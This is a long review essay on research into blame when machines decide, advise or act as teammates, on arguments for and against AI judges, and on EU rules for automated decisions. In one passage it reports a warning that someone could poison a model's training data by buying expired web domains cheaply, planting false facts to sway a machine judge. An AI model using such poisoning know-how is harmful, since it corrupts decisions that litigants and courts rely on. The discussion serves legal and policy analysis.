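People differ in how averse they are to machine decisions, and trust in technology explains little of the variation. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) describes an Italian questionnaire that 610 people completed between late 2022 and early 2024. It asked whether they would prefer AI or people to judge criminal cases, job interviews and loan applications, and whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend's directions. People who trusted automation more were more willing to let AI judge a criminal case, but the correlation was only 0.18, so trust accounted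 for about 3 per cent of the variation in answers. The correlation was similarly weak for the navigation system, at 0.16. People who valued authority more were slightly less willing to let AI judge a criminal case.

These results may not apply to the wider population. The researchers started with computer science students in Milan and relied on participants to recruit others, and over 60 per cent of the sample was under 26.

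### Handing over a choice of one's own

In most of these studies, people judged decisions that someone else would make. People who face a difficult choice themselves may see a machine differently, because it can relieve them of having to choose.

Early evidence suggested that people are averse to machines in this situation too. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) let laboratory participants delegate a task that affected another person's payment. The participants were reluctant to delegate it to a machine, and observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither the machine's perceived usefulness nor people's trust in it explained this, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people are averse to machine use itself in such tasks.

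*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a much larger project, found the opposite in two experiments with 5,639 participants. Participants decided which of two real charities would receive a donation. One donation would pay for a mosquito net for one child, and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both protect young children from conditions that are often fatal. The net was the default, so participants had to switch the donation to help the seven, as in the trolley problem. They could also delegate the choice, some to another participant and others to an AI. If they delegated, they never learned what the delegate chose. The researchers paid out one donation in ten.

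People delegated significantly more often to an AI than to another person. In the first experiment, this was true whether they were choosing which donation to make or which one to cancel. A human delegate had no extra decision to make, because the researchers used the choice that participant had made anyway, so a wish to spare someone a hard choice doesn't explain the difference.

Hüholt and Szech think that people wanted to avoid responsibility and convinced themselves that the AI would choose well. Participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. They may also have taken the experimenter's offer of an AI delegate as an endorsement, but that would not obviously explain why real donations made a difference.

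Gogoll and Uhl's opposite result is harder to explain. Their task was mathematical and had right answers, so participants who kept the task risked a mistake but didn't face a moral dilemma. Choosing between one child and seven is more uncomfortable, and people may prefer a machine when they most want to avoid choosing. People also became much more familiar with AI between the two projects. In either case, the director's willingness to use a machine is weak evidence that applicants will accept its decisions. In a study of an imaginary layoff that Hüholt and Szech cite, some decision-makers were drawn to AI, mainly to ease the burden of responsibility, but the affected employees preferred a human to decide.

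### Does a machine take the punishment?

If ordinary people reason about responsibility gaps as Matthias does, they should blame and punish a principal less when a machine causes the harm. But Bartling and Fischbacher found in 2012 that human delegates also take some of the punishment, and in later experiments people sometimes blamed delegates who had no real power over the outcome. An experiment therefore has to compare machines with human delegates to show that machines affect blame and punishment differently.

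The opposite prediction is also plausible. People who want to punish someone but can't punish a machine may punish the nearest human instead, who then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, who had nothing to do with her death.

That example comes from *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), which tested the first prediction with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another person for about half the participants and, for the rest, an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room did. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money only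 if it was correct. That third person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4, depending on whether the participant had delegated and whether the answer was right.

After a wrong answer, people on average still gave the principal a small reward, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. In the group with human delegates, principals who had relied on their own work received €0.73 and those who had delegated received €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the group with the algorithm, the figures were €0.85 and €1.30, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape some punishment by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to a person.

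The data support this only weakly. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the two groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test. A rough calculation from the published averages and significance levels suggests that a gap this large would arise about one time in five even if the kind of delegate made no difference. People also gave an extra €0.32 to principals whose algorithm succeeded, though this wasn't significant. They may just have thought slightly better of principals who used the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

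Participants didn't exploit any such leniency. The share who delegated was 56 per cent when they could delegate to the algorithm and 46 per cent when they could delegate to a person, which isn't a significant difference. Those who expected to have made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, as someone would be if she wanted the third person to get the money.

People seem to feel about as responsible for a decision they share with a machine as for one they share with another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, used a version of the dictator game, in which someone decides how much money to share with a recipient who has no say. Either two people or a person and a machine made the decision together. The type of partner had no detectable effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, insignificant effect on what they chose.

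### Following bad advice

Someone who takes a machine's advice still makes the final decision, so she has less of an excuse than someone who delegates it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examines how others treat her. Participants first chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Before choosing, some read advice to be selfish or generous, written by a person or by GPT-4.

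The researchers then recruited 633 Americans as evaluators and told them what each decision-maker had done and what kind of advice she had received. Each evaluator had 70 points, worth £2.80, and could spend up to 20 of them to punish the decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. This is a stricter test than asking for an opinion, because evaluators had to risk their own money to punish someone.

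Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice. They spent 4.35 points if she had followed a person's advice to be selfish and 4.33 if she had followed the AI's, so selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth in both cases. If she had ignored advice to be generous, they spent 6.21 points when a person had written it and 6.03 when the AI had. The experiment had many evaluators, and its results make it unlikely that the source changed the punishment for following selfish advice by more than about a third of a point.

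Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for the AI. Evaluators therefore held her slightly more responsible when the advice came from the AI, but they didn't punish her more for it.

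Leib and colleagues suggest several reasons for this mismatch. Evaluators may have been unwilling to pay for more punishment, or they may have ignored the adviser because they could punish only the decision-maker. The simplest explanation is that two points out of 100 is a very small difference. When a selfish decision-maker had followed a human adviser's selfish advice, rather than ignored generous advice, evaluators gave the adviser 22 points more responsibility and spent about 1.9 points less on punishing the decision-maker. At that rate, a two-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by less than 0.2 points, too little for the experiment to detect reliably. The comparison of responsibility was also exploratory, so it should be tested again before anyone relies on it much.

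### When the teammate is a machine

The clearest evidence that people are blamed more when they work with a machine than with another person comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a team that processed loan applications at a bank, made up of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. An audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two.

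Participants assigned the employee between 7 and 14 more points out of 100 when the other team member was an AI. This was true for serious wrongs, such as falsifying clients' financial information, and for minor ones, such as putting the wrong file numbers on applications. It was also true when participants imagined that they were the employee. In the fourth study, they gave themselves 55.6 points if they worked with an AI and 45.3 if they worked with a colleague. An employee called Jo received 64.1 and 55.1 points in the same situations. Participants gave themselves fewer points than Jo received, but the gap was not noticeably larger when the teammate was an AI.

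Participants regarded the AI as less free to act than a human colleague, and in the second study this accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind they thought it had did not explain their answers. This need not conflict with Bigman and Gray's findings, because Bigman and Gray asked who should make a decision, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked who was responsible for one already made. For example, someone might want a judge to have feelings and still excuse an official because he was following orders.

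The studies were not preregistered, they all involved bank loans, and they measured only what people said. A more serious limitation is that the sliders didn't let participants assign responsibility to the bank or the company that built the AI, or say that nobody was responsible. A participant who thought that a machine can't be responsible for anything, and that the bank's managers were at fault, could only move the slider towards the employee. In the first study, participants who imagined working with an AI still gave themselves only 47.8 points, assigning slightly more than half of the responsibility to the machine.

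By contrast, Feier and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed a human who monitored an AI less than one who worked without it. People may also judge the monitor by a different standard. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments with 1,811 people on crashes in which some harm was unavoidable. People judged drivers of ordinary cars by whether they had minimized harm. When judging someone who monitored an automated car, they gave more weight to deontological considerations, roughly duties that apply whatever the consequences. People could therefore criticize a driver and a monitor differently for the same choice in a crash, and measuring only the amount of blame would not explain the difference.

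### Why the results differ

The experiments gave machines different roles and measured different reactions. The table shows how people treated someone who had a machine as a partner, adviser or delegate, compared with someone who had a human in the same role.

| Experiment | What the machine did | What the researchers measured | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Shared a decision about money | Her own feelings of responsibility and guilt | No difference found |
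| Feier and colleagues | Carried out a task | Changes to her pay | Perhaps more lenient after a failure |
| Leib and colleagues | Gave advice | Punishment that cost the punisher money | No difference found |
| Leib and colleagues | Gave advice | Stated responsibility | Slightly more responsible if she followed it |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked as a teammate | Stated responsibility | More responsible |

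These results may differ because the human's own contribution was clearer in some cases than in others. Everybody knew that the selfish decision-maker had chosen to keep all the points, so the source of her advice made little difference. In the bank case, nobody knew who had caused the harm, so participants had to guess, and many assumed that the employee had more freedom than the AI. This may also explain why Kirchkamp and Strobel found no effect when people shared a decision with a machine, since each participant knew what she had chosen.

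A principal who delegates the whole task can instead argue that her choice of delegate was reasonable. In the puzzle experiment, she had seen how often the delegate made mistakes, and she gained nothing when it failed. The algorithm was as reliable as a person, so there was little reason to punish her for choosing it. People might be much less forgiving if she had known that the algorithm would cheat and had profited from the cheating.

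The type of measurement probably matters too. Rating an employee ten points more responsible is free, and people may not act on that rating when they have to pay to punish. But no experiment here varied the machine's role while keeping the measure and the wrongdoing the same, so all these explanations are still guesses.

If they are right, the benefit agency's staff would not share the blame in proportion to their power. The caseworker resembles the employee in the bank, because she works alongside the system and an outsider can't tell which of them caused the refusal. The director is more like the principal in the puzzle experiment, who handed over the task and was not involved when it went wrong. People might then blame the caseworker more because she worked with a machine, and perhaps blame the director less because he delegated to one, even though he chose the system and she had four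 minutes per file.

### Whom people blame and who deserves it

These experiments give little support to the idea that people stop blaming humans once a machine is involved. But they could hardly have found that people blame no one, because the bank study made participants divide all the responsibility between two parties, and so did the advice study when it asked who was responsible. The advice study did let evaluators refuse to punish anyone, and 155 of the 633 never spent a point on punishment. These evaluators also punished no one in the cases without a machine, so machines can't be the reason.

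Matthias's argument is about who deserves blame, so evidence about whom people actually blame can't refute it. Participants in the bank study held an employee responsible without any evidence that she could have foreseen or prevented the mistake. Matthias could say that this is the injustice his argument warns against. Similarly, if observers did treat principals leniently for using an algorithm, that wouldn't show that those principals deserved leniency.

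The findings matter more to philosophers like Tigard, who think that responsibility depends on people's practices. As he would expect, participants in these studies extended those practices to new machines fairly easily. But their blame in the bank case may not have been fitting.

Danaher's retribution gap rests partly on the prediction that people will keep looking for someone to punish, which experiments can test more directly. The bank study suggests that people may blame whichever human is closest, but it doesn't show whether this satisfies them, or whether they would still blame the employee if they could choose the managers or nobody. An experiment could offer all three options and vary whether anyone had reason to foresee the mistake. If people still blamed the employee when nobody could have foreseen it, they would be making her a scapegoat.

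## Should a machine judge legal cases?

The woman whose claim the benefit system refused can appeal to a tribunal, which will decide whether she meets the legislature's test. Some lawyers think a machine could one day hear that appeal too.

### What a judgment needs

A tribunal that tossed a coin might award money to a claimant who was owed it. The outcome would be correct, but the claimant would not have received a judgment. A judgment also needs reasons that justify the result, so that the loser can see why she lost and a higher court can check the decision. Each side must have had a chance to present its case and answer the other's. Others must also be able to hold the judge to account, for example by overturning the decision or, in an extreme case, removing the judge from office.

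A hearing can change the result of a case. Cynthia Norton, an American bankruptcy judge, says in an interview that she has been surprised by how often she expected to rule one way and ruled the other after hearing the evidence and arguments (Norton and Rapoport, 2025).

Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills to find out what happened, the legal skills to assess it and the ability to justify the decision. The social skills look hardest for a machine that only reads documents, since a judge may need to notice that a witness is frightened or that the applicant has misunderstood a question. Giving written reasons is more promising, because language models produce text. The best-known argument for machine judges starts from these written reasons.

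### Judging the judge by the opinion

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argues that people should assess a machine judge by the quality of its opinions, whether or not it reasons as people do. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A panel compares the program's work with that of several people, and the program passes if it does at least as well as the average person. Volokh thinks people should in principle accept a program as a judge if it could write opinions as persuasive as those of human judges and its operators could protect it from hacking.

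He tests for persuasion because people rarely have an independent way to check whether a disputed legal decision is correct. They already evaluate human judges' opinions by whether the arguments convince them. If a program drafted opinions and judges kept signing them almost unchanged, requiring their signatures would add little except delay and expense.

Delay and expense matter a great deal to people who can't afford a lawyer. In *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) quotes the federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas, who believes that AI can expand legal help and make it much cheaper. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, Lat suggests that courts try AI in minor cases if all the parties consent. He was about to contest a traffic ticket and says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot".

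Mystal doubts such promises because he expects AI to reproduce the racism in past decisions and because private companies own these systems. A losing litigant can't examine the program's reasoning or challenge it on appeal, and the owner could secretly change the program if it disliked the results. Volokh's condition about hacking may also be hard to meet. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a speaker's warning, based on a paper by Google researchers, that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60. A company with a large claim before a machine judge would have a strong motive to do this.

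It is unclear whether current models could win Volokh's contest. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. The AI answers won 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons with professors' answers. But explaining contract law to a student is easier than settling a dispute in which both sides have good arguments. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the Polish exam for people who want to decide disputes about public contracts, which includes writing a judgment. The models invented material, cited the wrong legal provisions and sometimes argued badly, though newer ones may do better.

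A bad opinion can also persuade. In Leib and colleagues' dice experiment, advice to lie influenced people who stood to gain by following it. Volokh's panel would have nothing to gain, but it would see only the opinion. That opinion might persuade everyone except the applicant if the program left her bad weeks out of the facts.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, tested the consistency of language models by giving them two cases that other researchers had already given to federal judges.

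The first was a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 judges (31 by Posner and Saran's count) 55 minutes to decide it from invented briefs on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. They also varied how the briefs portrayed the defendant, which should have made no legal difference.

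Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn report that the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy, but not what the defendant was like.

When Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, they found the opposite. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students who had taken part in the same experiment. They also asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Posner and Saran had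 Claude write and then lightly edited.

The second case was a car accident. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide it. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, both parties lived in the other state, and the judges had to choose which state's law applied. Some imagined they sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others imagined they sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, so the case had eight versions.

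Posner and Saran reported their follow-up in *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while 52 per cent of the judges did so, or about 32 of 61. *AI jako soudce*, an article from the Czech technology publication Computertrends, also gives the results for other models.

| Who decided | How often they followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
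| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Only two models were perfectly consistent, and GPT-4.1 did no better than the judges. The perfect scores come from a single legal question in eight versions. Klerman and Spamann's work had also been public since 2021, so GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, may have learned from discussions of the case in its training data. Federal judges usually have clerks to research technical questions like this one, so a 50-minute experiment may understate how well their courts handle them.

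The judges do not seem to have been guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) report that many chose full compensation for the injured person even where the law seemed to cap damages. A judge who always picked the state without a cap would follow the law in half of the eight versions. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* adds that every judge followed the law in two of the Wyoming versions. Each version had only seven or eight judges, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

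Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges this time, so the finding that it sways them comes from the war-crimes case alone, which had about 16 judges per defendant. The effect might apply to defendants accused of atrocities but not to drivers, or the finding might partly reflect chance.

### Is it a weakness to follow the rules every time?

Posner doubts that such consistency would make a good judge. In an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The war-crimes paper makes the same argument more fully, in passages quoted by Norton and Rapoport. According to the paper, GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and professional judges are presumably better than students, so GPT-4o must be worse than the professionals. On this view, one strength of human judges is that they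 can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a morally or socially bad result.

In his lecture, Posner also described a "paradox of the official story". Judges publicly justify their decisions in terms of rules, regardless of their actual reasons. Language models learn from those public justifications, so they may be better at imitating judges' stated reasoning than their actual reasoning.

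The comparison with students is less convincing than it looks. Experienced judges can be better than students at most parts of the job and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The judges in the war-crimes case responded to how the briefs portrayed a man, which is different from noticing that a rule is unjust. The accident case is a better example for Posner, because a judge who refuses to apply a cap on damages may believe that the cap leaves a badly injured person with too little.

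A defender of rule-following could answer that the legislature presumably knew this when it wrote the cap, and that voters can remove legislators but not federal judges. People also need to know the law in advance, and they can't plan around a judge's private sense of fairness. Secret departures from the rule are worse, because the losing side can't challenge on appeal a reason that the opinion leaves out.

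Norton shows that a judge can follow a rule without pretending to like it. When the law compels a result that she thinks will create a bad precedent, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote explaining that a higher court's decision binds her, and she might urge that court to reconsider. This keeps the decision predictable while alerting the people who can change the law to a problem with it. A machine could write such a footnote, but only if it noticed that the result was bad.

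*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

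The models' formalism therefore depends partly on their instructions, and whoever writes the instructions decides which kind of judge the machine will be. That is a more serious problem than following rules too strictly. A legislature could reasonably choose strict judges or lenient ones, but in most legal systems a judge is supposed to follow a rule in ordinary cases and recognise the rare case it doesn't fit.

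The legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whose article Jotwell reviews, call this individualized judging "equitable justice". They contrast it with "codified justice", which routinely applies standard procedures to the facts. A society could value both and use machines mainly for codified justice. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Claude's draft likewise proposed that AI might be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubt there are many such cases.

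Uniform decisions can also prevent the law from improving. Suppose an old precedent holds that anyone with 15 good days a month can work. A machine that always follows precedent will reject the applicant's appeal and every appeal like it. Among a hundred human judges, a few might realise that good days are no use to an employer if nobody can predict them, and one of their opinions might persuade a higher court to change the precedent. But the people who happened to come before the other judges would still have lost.

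### Why should Tom pay Chris?

Posner's doubts are about how models decide. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) objects even to a machine judge whose decisions are indistinguishable from a good human judge's.

He imagines a "syntax monster" that has studied the patterns in existing texts so thoroughly that it can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's imagined Martians, who know physics so well that they can predict human behaviour from the positions of particles. Suppose the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The monster could reply only that certain patterns of letters tend to follow others, and a Martian judge only that certain particles were in certain places. Neither reply explains why Tom *ought* to pay. If a human judge could say only that she had missed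 lunch, and that hungry judges are harsh, Tom could reasonably refuse to pay.

The argument has four steps:

1. A valid legal decision must rest on a rationale, meaning reasons that can answer the question of why the loser ought to do what the judge orders.
2. Facts about what causes a decision, or what usually goes with it, cannot answer that question.
3. An AI judge, whatever its design, decides on the basis of such facts.
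4. So its decisions lack the required rationale, even when they match a good judge's decisions exactly.

The argument is harder to make against a system that writes good reasons. By assumption, the monster writes the judgment that a good judge would have written, so the judgment contains her reasons. It may explain that Tom borrowed ten shillings and promised to repay them by May. Tom can check whether he did, and his lawyer can attack the reasoning on appeal. Tom can therefore find the answer to his question in the judgment, even if the monster can't give him one. Afrouzi's complaint must then be that the reasons in the judgment did not produce the decision.

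The judges in the war-crimes experiment seem to have the same fault, since their opinions left out what apparently swayed them. But nobody treats a real judgment as invalid just because the judge decided first and found the reasons later. Courts of appeal examine the reasons a judge gave and rarely ask how she reached her decision.

Afrouzi can reply that a human judge at least hopes that her reasons justify her decision. She may also change her mind when she can't find good ones, as some judges do when an opinion "won't write". The monster can't do this, but only because Afrouzi stipulated that it isn't looking for reasons. A language model might draft an argument, find a flaw and reverse its conclusion. Whether it would be responding to the flaw is part of the earlier dispute about acting for the right reasons. Posner thinks it unclear whether the reasons that AI systems give are what actually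 motivates their decisions, although his paradox raises the same doubt about people.

### When the law asks for moral judgement

Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, agrees that prediction isn't enough for some purposes, but thinks it is for others. He imagines a program called Hercules, named after the ideal judge in Ronald Dworkin's legal philosophy, which predicts legal outcomes better than the best lawyers. In his example, a company that makes self-driving cars wants to know whether a car may save its passenger by hitting a group of pedestrians. If the company only wants to avoid being sued, it can use Hercules to predict how courts are likely to rule.

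But suppose the company believes it has a moral duty to obey the law and wants to know what the law requires. Hercules may report three ways courts could read the law and the probability of each. Somebody still has to decide which reading is best, and Davis argues that this takes moral judgement. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can say what the law is without making moral judgements. Davis thinks people can if they only want to describe or predict the law, but not if they want it to guide them morally.

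A judge is often in the second position. A trial judge might sometimes only need to predict what a higher court would do, but a judge on the highest court has no higher court to predict. If she asked Hercules how her court would rule, the answer would depend partly on the decision she was trying to make.

Davis's objection is weaker against a machine that can argue well for one reading of the law. He accepts that computers might displace both lawyers and judges if they could make moral judgements as well as predictions. His objection also applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. If the only question is whether the applicant filed her appeal within 28 days, no moral judgement is necessary, though deciding whether somebody with unpredictable good days "cannot work reliably" probably requires some.

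Legal tests that refer to a "reasonable person" are harder to classify. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that chatbots came close to people's judgements of what is reasonable in some areas but showed worrying trends. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites similar evidence from Choi's study of how people and models understand legal language. Three models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer, and a typical person's were 21 to 23 points away, so a model was about as good a guide to ordinary opinion as one person. The models also disagreed with one another much less than people do, so asking more models might not add the variety that a jury has.

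If "reasonable" means what most people would think is reasonable, predicting their answers may be enough to apply the law. But if it means what people should think is reasonable, an accurate prediction can still give the wrong legal answer. For example, most drivers in a town might think it reasonable to text at traffic lights, and a court could still hold that it is careless.

### Who may judge whom?

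The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that a trial involves more than a well-reasoned decision. He thinks the person on trial needs a judge who can answer for the verdict, and that a machine can't provide a form of reciprocity that exists between judge and judged. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a related argument that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A judge who sends a man to prison for theft could one day be tried for theft herself under the same law.

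Giving good reasons for a decision does not meet this objection, because explaining a decision is different from answering for it. But human judges answer for their decisions less than the objection implies. American federal judges usually keep their posts for life, and people generally can't sue them over their rulings. Judges answer mainly through appeals and public criticism, and people could also appeal against and criticise a machine's decisions. Unlike a machine, though, a judge can feel ashamed of a bad decision and her colleagues can think less of her, which may make her more careful with the next one.

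Reciprocity can also be rather theoretical. A wealthy judge will probably never apply for a disability benefit, but she could fall ill, and she would then depend on the same test and on someone else's reading of it. Posner told his audience that in a close case, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This preference seems closer to Tasioulas's view than to a worry about accuracy.

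Juries are a harder case because they normally give no reasons. Volokh's contest can't compare a jury with a machine if the jury says only "guilty". Juries also wouldn't normally meet Afrouzi's demand for a rationale. If a jury's verdict is legitimate, its legitimacy must depend largely on who the jurors are and how they reach the verdict.

In the film *Mercy*, an AI judge gives a police officer accused of murdering his wife a "guilt score" of 97.5 per cent. He will die unless he lowers it to 92 per cent within 90 minutes. Chakravarti (2026), who studies juries, argues in an essay about the film that such a score measures only the quantity of uncertainty. Jurors also have to consider its quality, such as whether their unease means that they should talk for longer or that the evidence isn't good enough.

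Chakravarti draws on the legal historian James Whitman, who traces "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians' fear of judging, a task they thought belonged to God. Requiring a unanimous vote to convict let jurors share a heavy moral responsibility. Chakravarti argues that doubt is part of judging guilt because it reminds jurors that they may be about to inflict pain on an innocent person and must be willing to bear responsibility for the verdict.

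A language model could write a moving paragraph about its doubts, but the paragraph would not show that the model minded being wrong. A program could still serve some of the purposes that doubt serves in jurors. It might list the weaknesses in the evidence more thoroughly than tired jurors would, or refuse to give a verdict when the evidence was weak. Jurors don't always have doubts, and some probably make up their minds during the opening speeches, then wait through the deliberations for the others to agree.

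Chakravarti could accept this and reply that such jurors are failing at their job, whereas a machine could never do it. That is a fair reply about what people owe a defendant, but how often jurors or a machine would convict him matters at least as much to an innocent defendant. If a machine made far fewer wrongful convictions than juries do, her argument would require sending more innocent people to prison to keep the decision with people who can feel its weight. She doesn't discuss that trade-off, and a defender of juries would need to say how many additional wrongful convictions are acceptable.

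### Would litigants think it fair?

People who think a court treated them fairly are more likely to obey it, so perceived fairness matters even if it doesn't settle who ought to judge. Bigman and Gray's participants found it much less acceptable for a computer to decide on parole than for a human committee to do so, but they were not considering a trial in which the computer had heard both sides.

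Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested the importance of a hearing in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In two experiments, ordinary people considered legal proceedings before either a human or an AI judge, and thought the human proceedings fairer. The gap shrank when the AI proceedings included a hearing and when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that the parties could express their views or that the judge would understand them.

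That is somewhat surprising if people share Tasioulas's concern for reciprocity, because making a machine more accurate would not satisfy that concern. It also suggests that the gap could narrow as people come to see AI as competent. Most people knew much less about language models when the researchers ran these experiments than they do now. But the participants were imagining a case, and it may be easier to forgive a machine for an imaginary defeat than for a real one. Lat had a real case when he said he would accept a judge-bot, although he risked only a traffic fine.

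## What does the law let machines decide, and who answers for it?

The law already limits which decisions machines can make. Most of these limits apply to officials, lenders and employers, and a few apply to judges.

### When is a decision automated?

The best-known limit is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is a website that automatically refuses an application for credit. A machine may decide alone in only three situations:

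1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

The word "solely" could make the rule easy to avoid, because an agency could have an employee approve every decision without reviewing it. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which count human involvement only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

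In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed another way around the rule. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score, it told her only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

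The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal. SCHUFA could say that the lender had decided, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The judges also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person affected never complains.

The ruling depended on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this finding shows the score to be a decision. The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score for the ban to apply, so the ban might not cover a bank that overrode one low score in three.

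### An explanation for a phone contract

A phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains the court's ruling on her case. According to the full judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her made her credit look very good. The company had told her only that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting".

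The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she couldn't use it to challenge the decision. It might be enough to tell her how much her data would have had to change to produce a different result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

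This partly closes the gap in moral accountability, since somebody must be able to explain the result. But the explanation can still leave out what matters most. The benefit agency could tell the applicant that she would have received the benefit if her file had recorded four fewer good days a month. She would then know how to challenge the decision, but not why anyone thought that counting good days was a sound way to apply the legislature's test.

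### Other places, other limits

Article 22 may change, though its ban remains in force for now. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the European Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. A draft compromise among the member states then appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups. In October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' common position on the wider package. The European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations can begin, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports.

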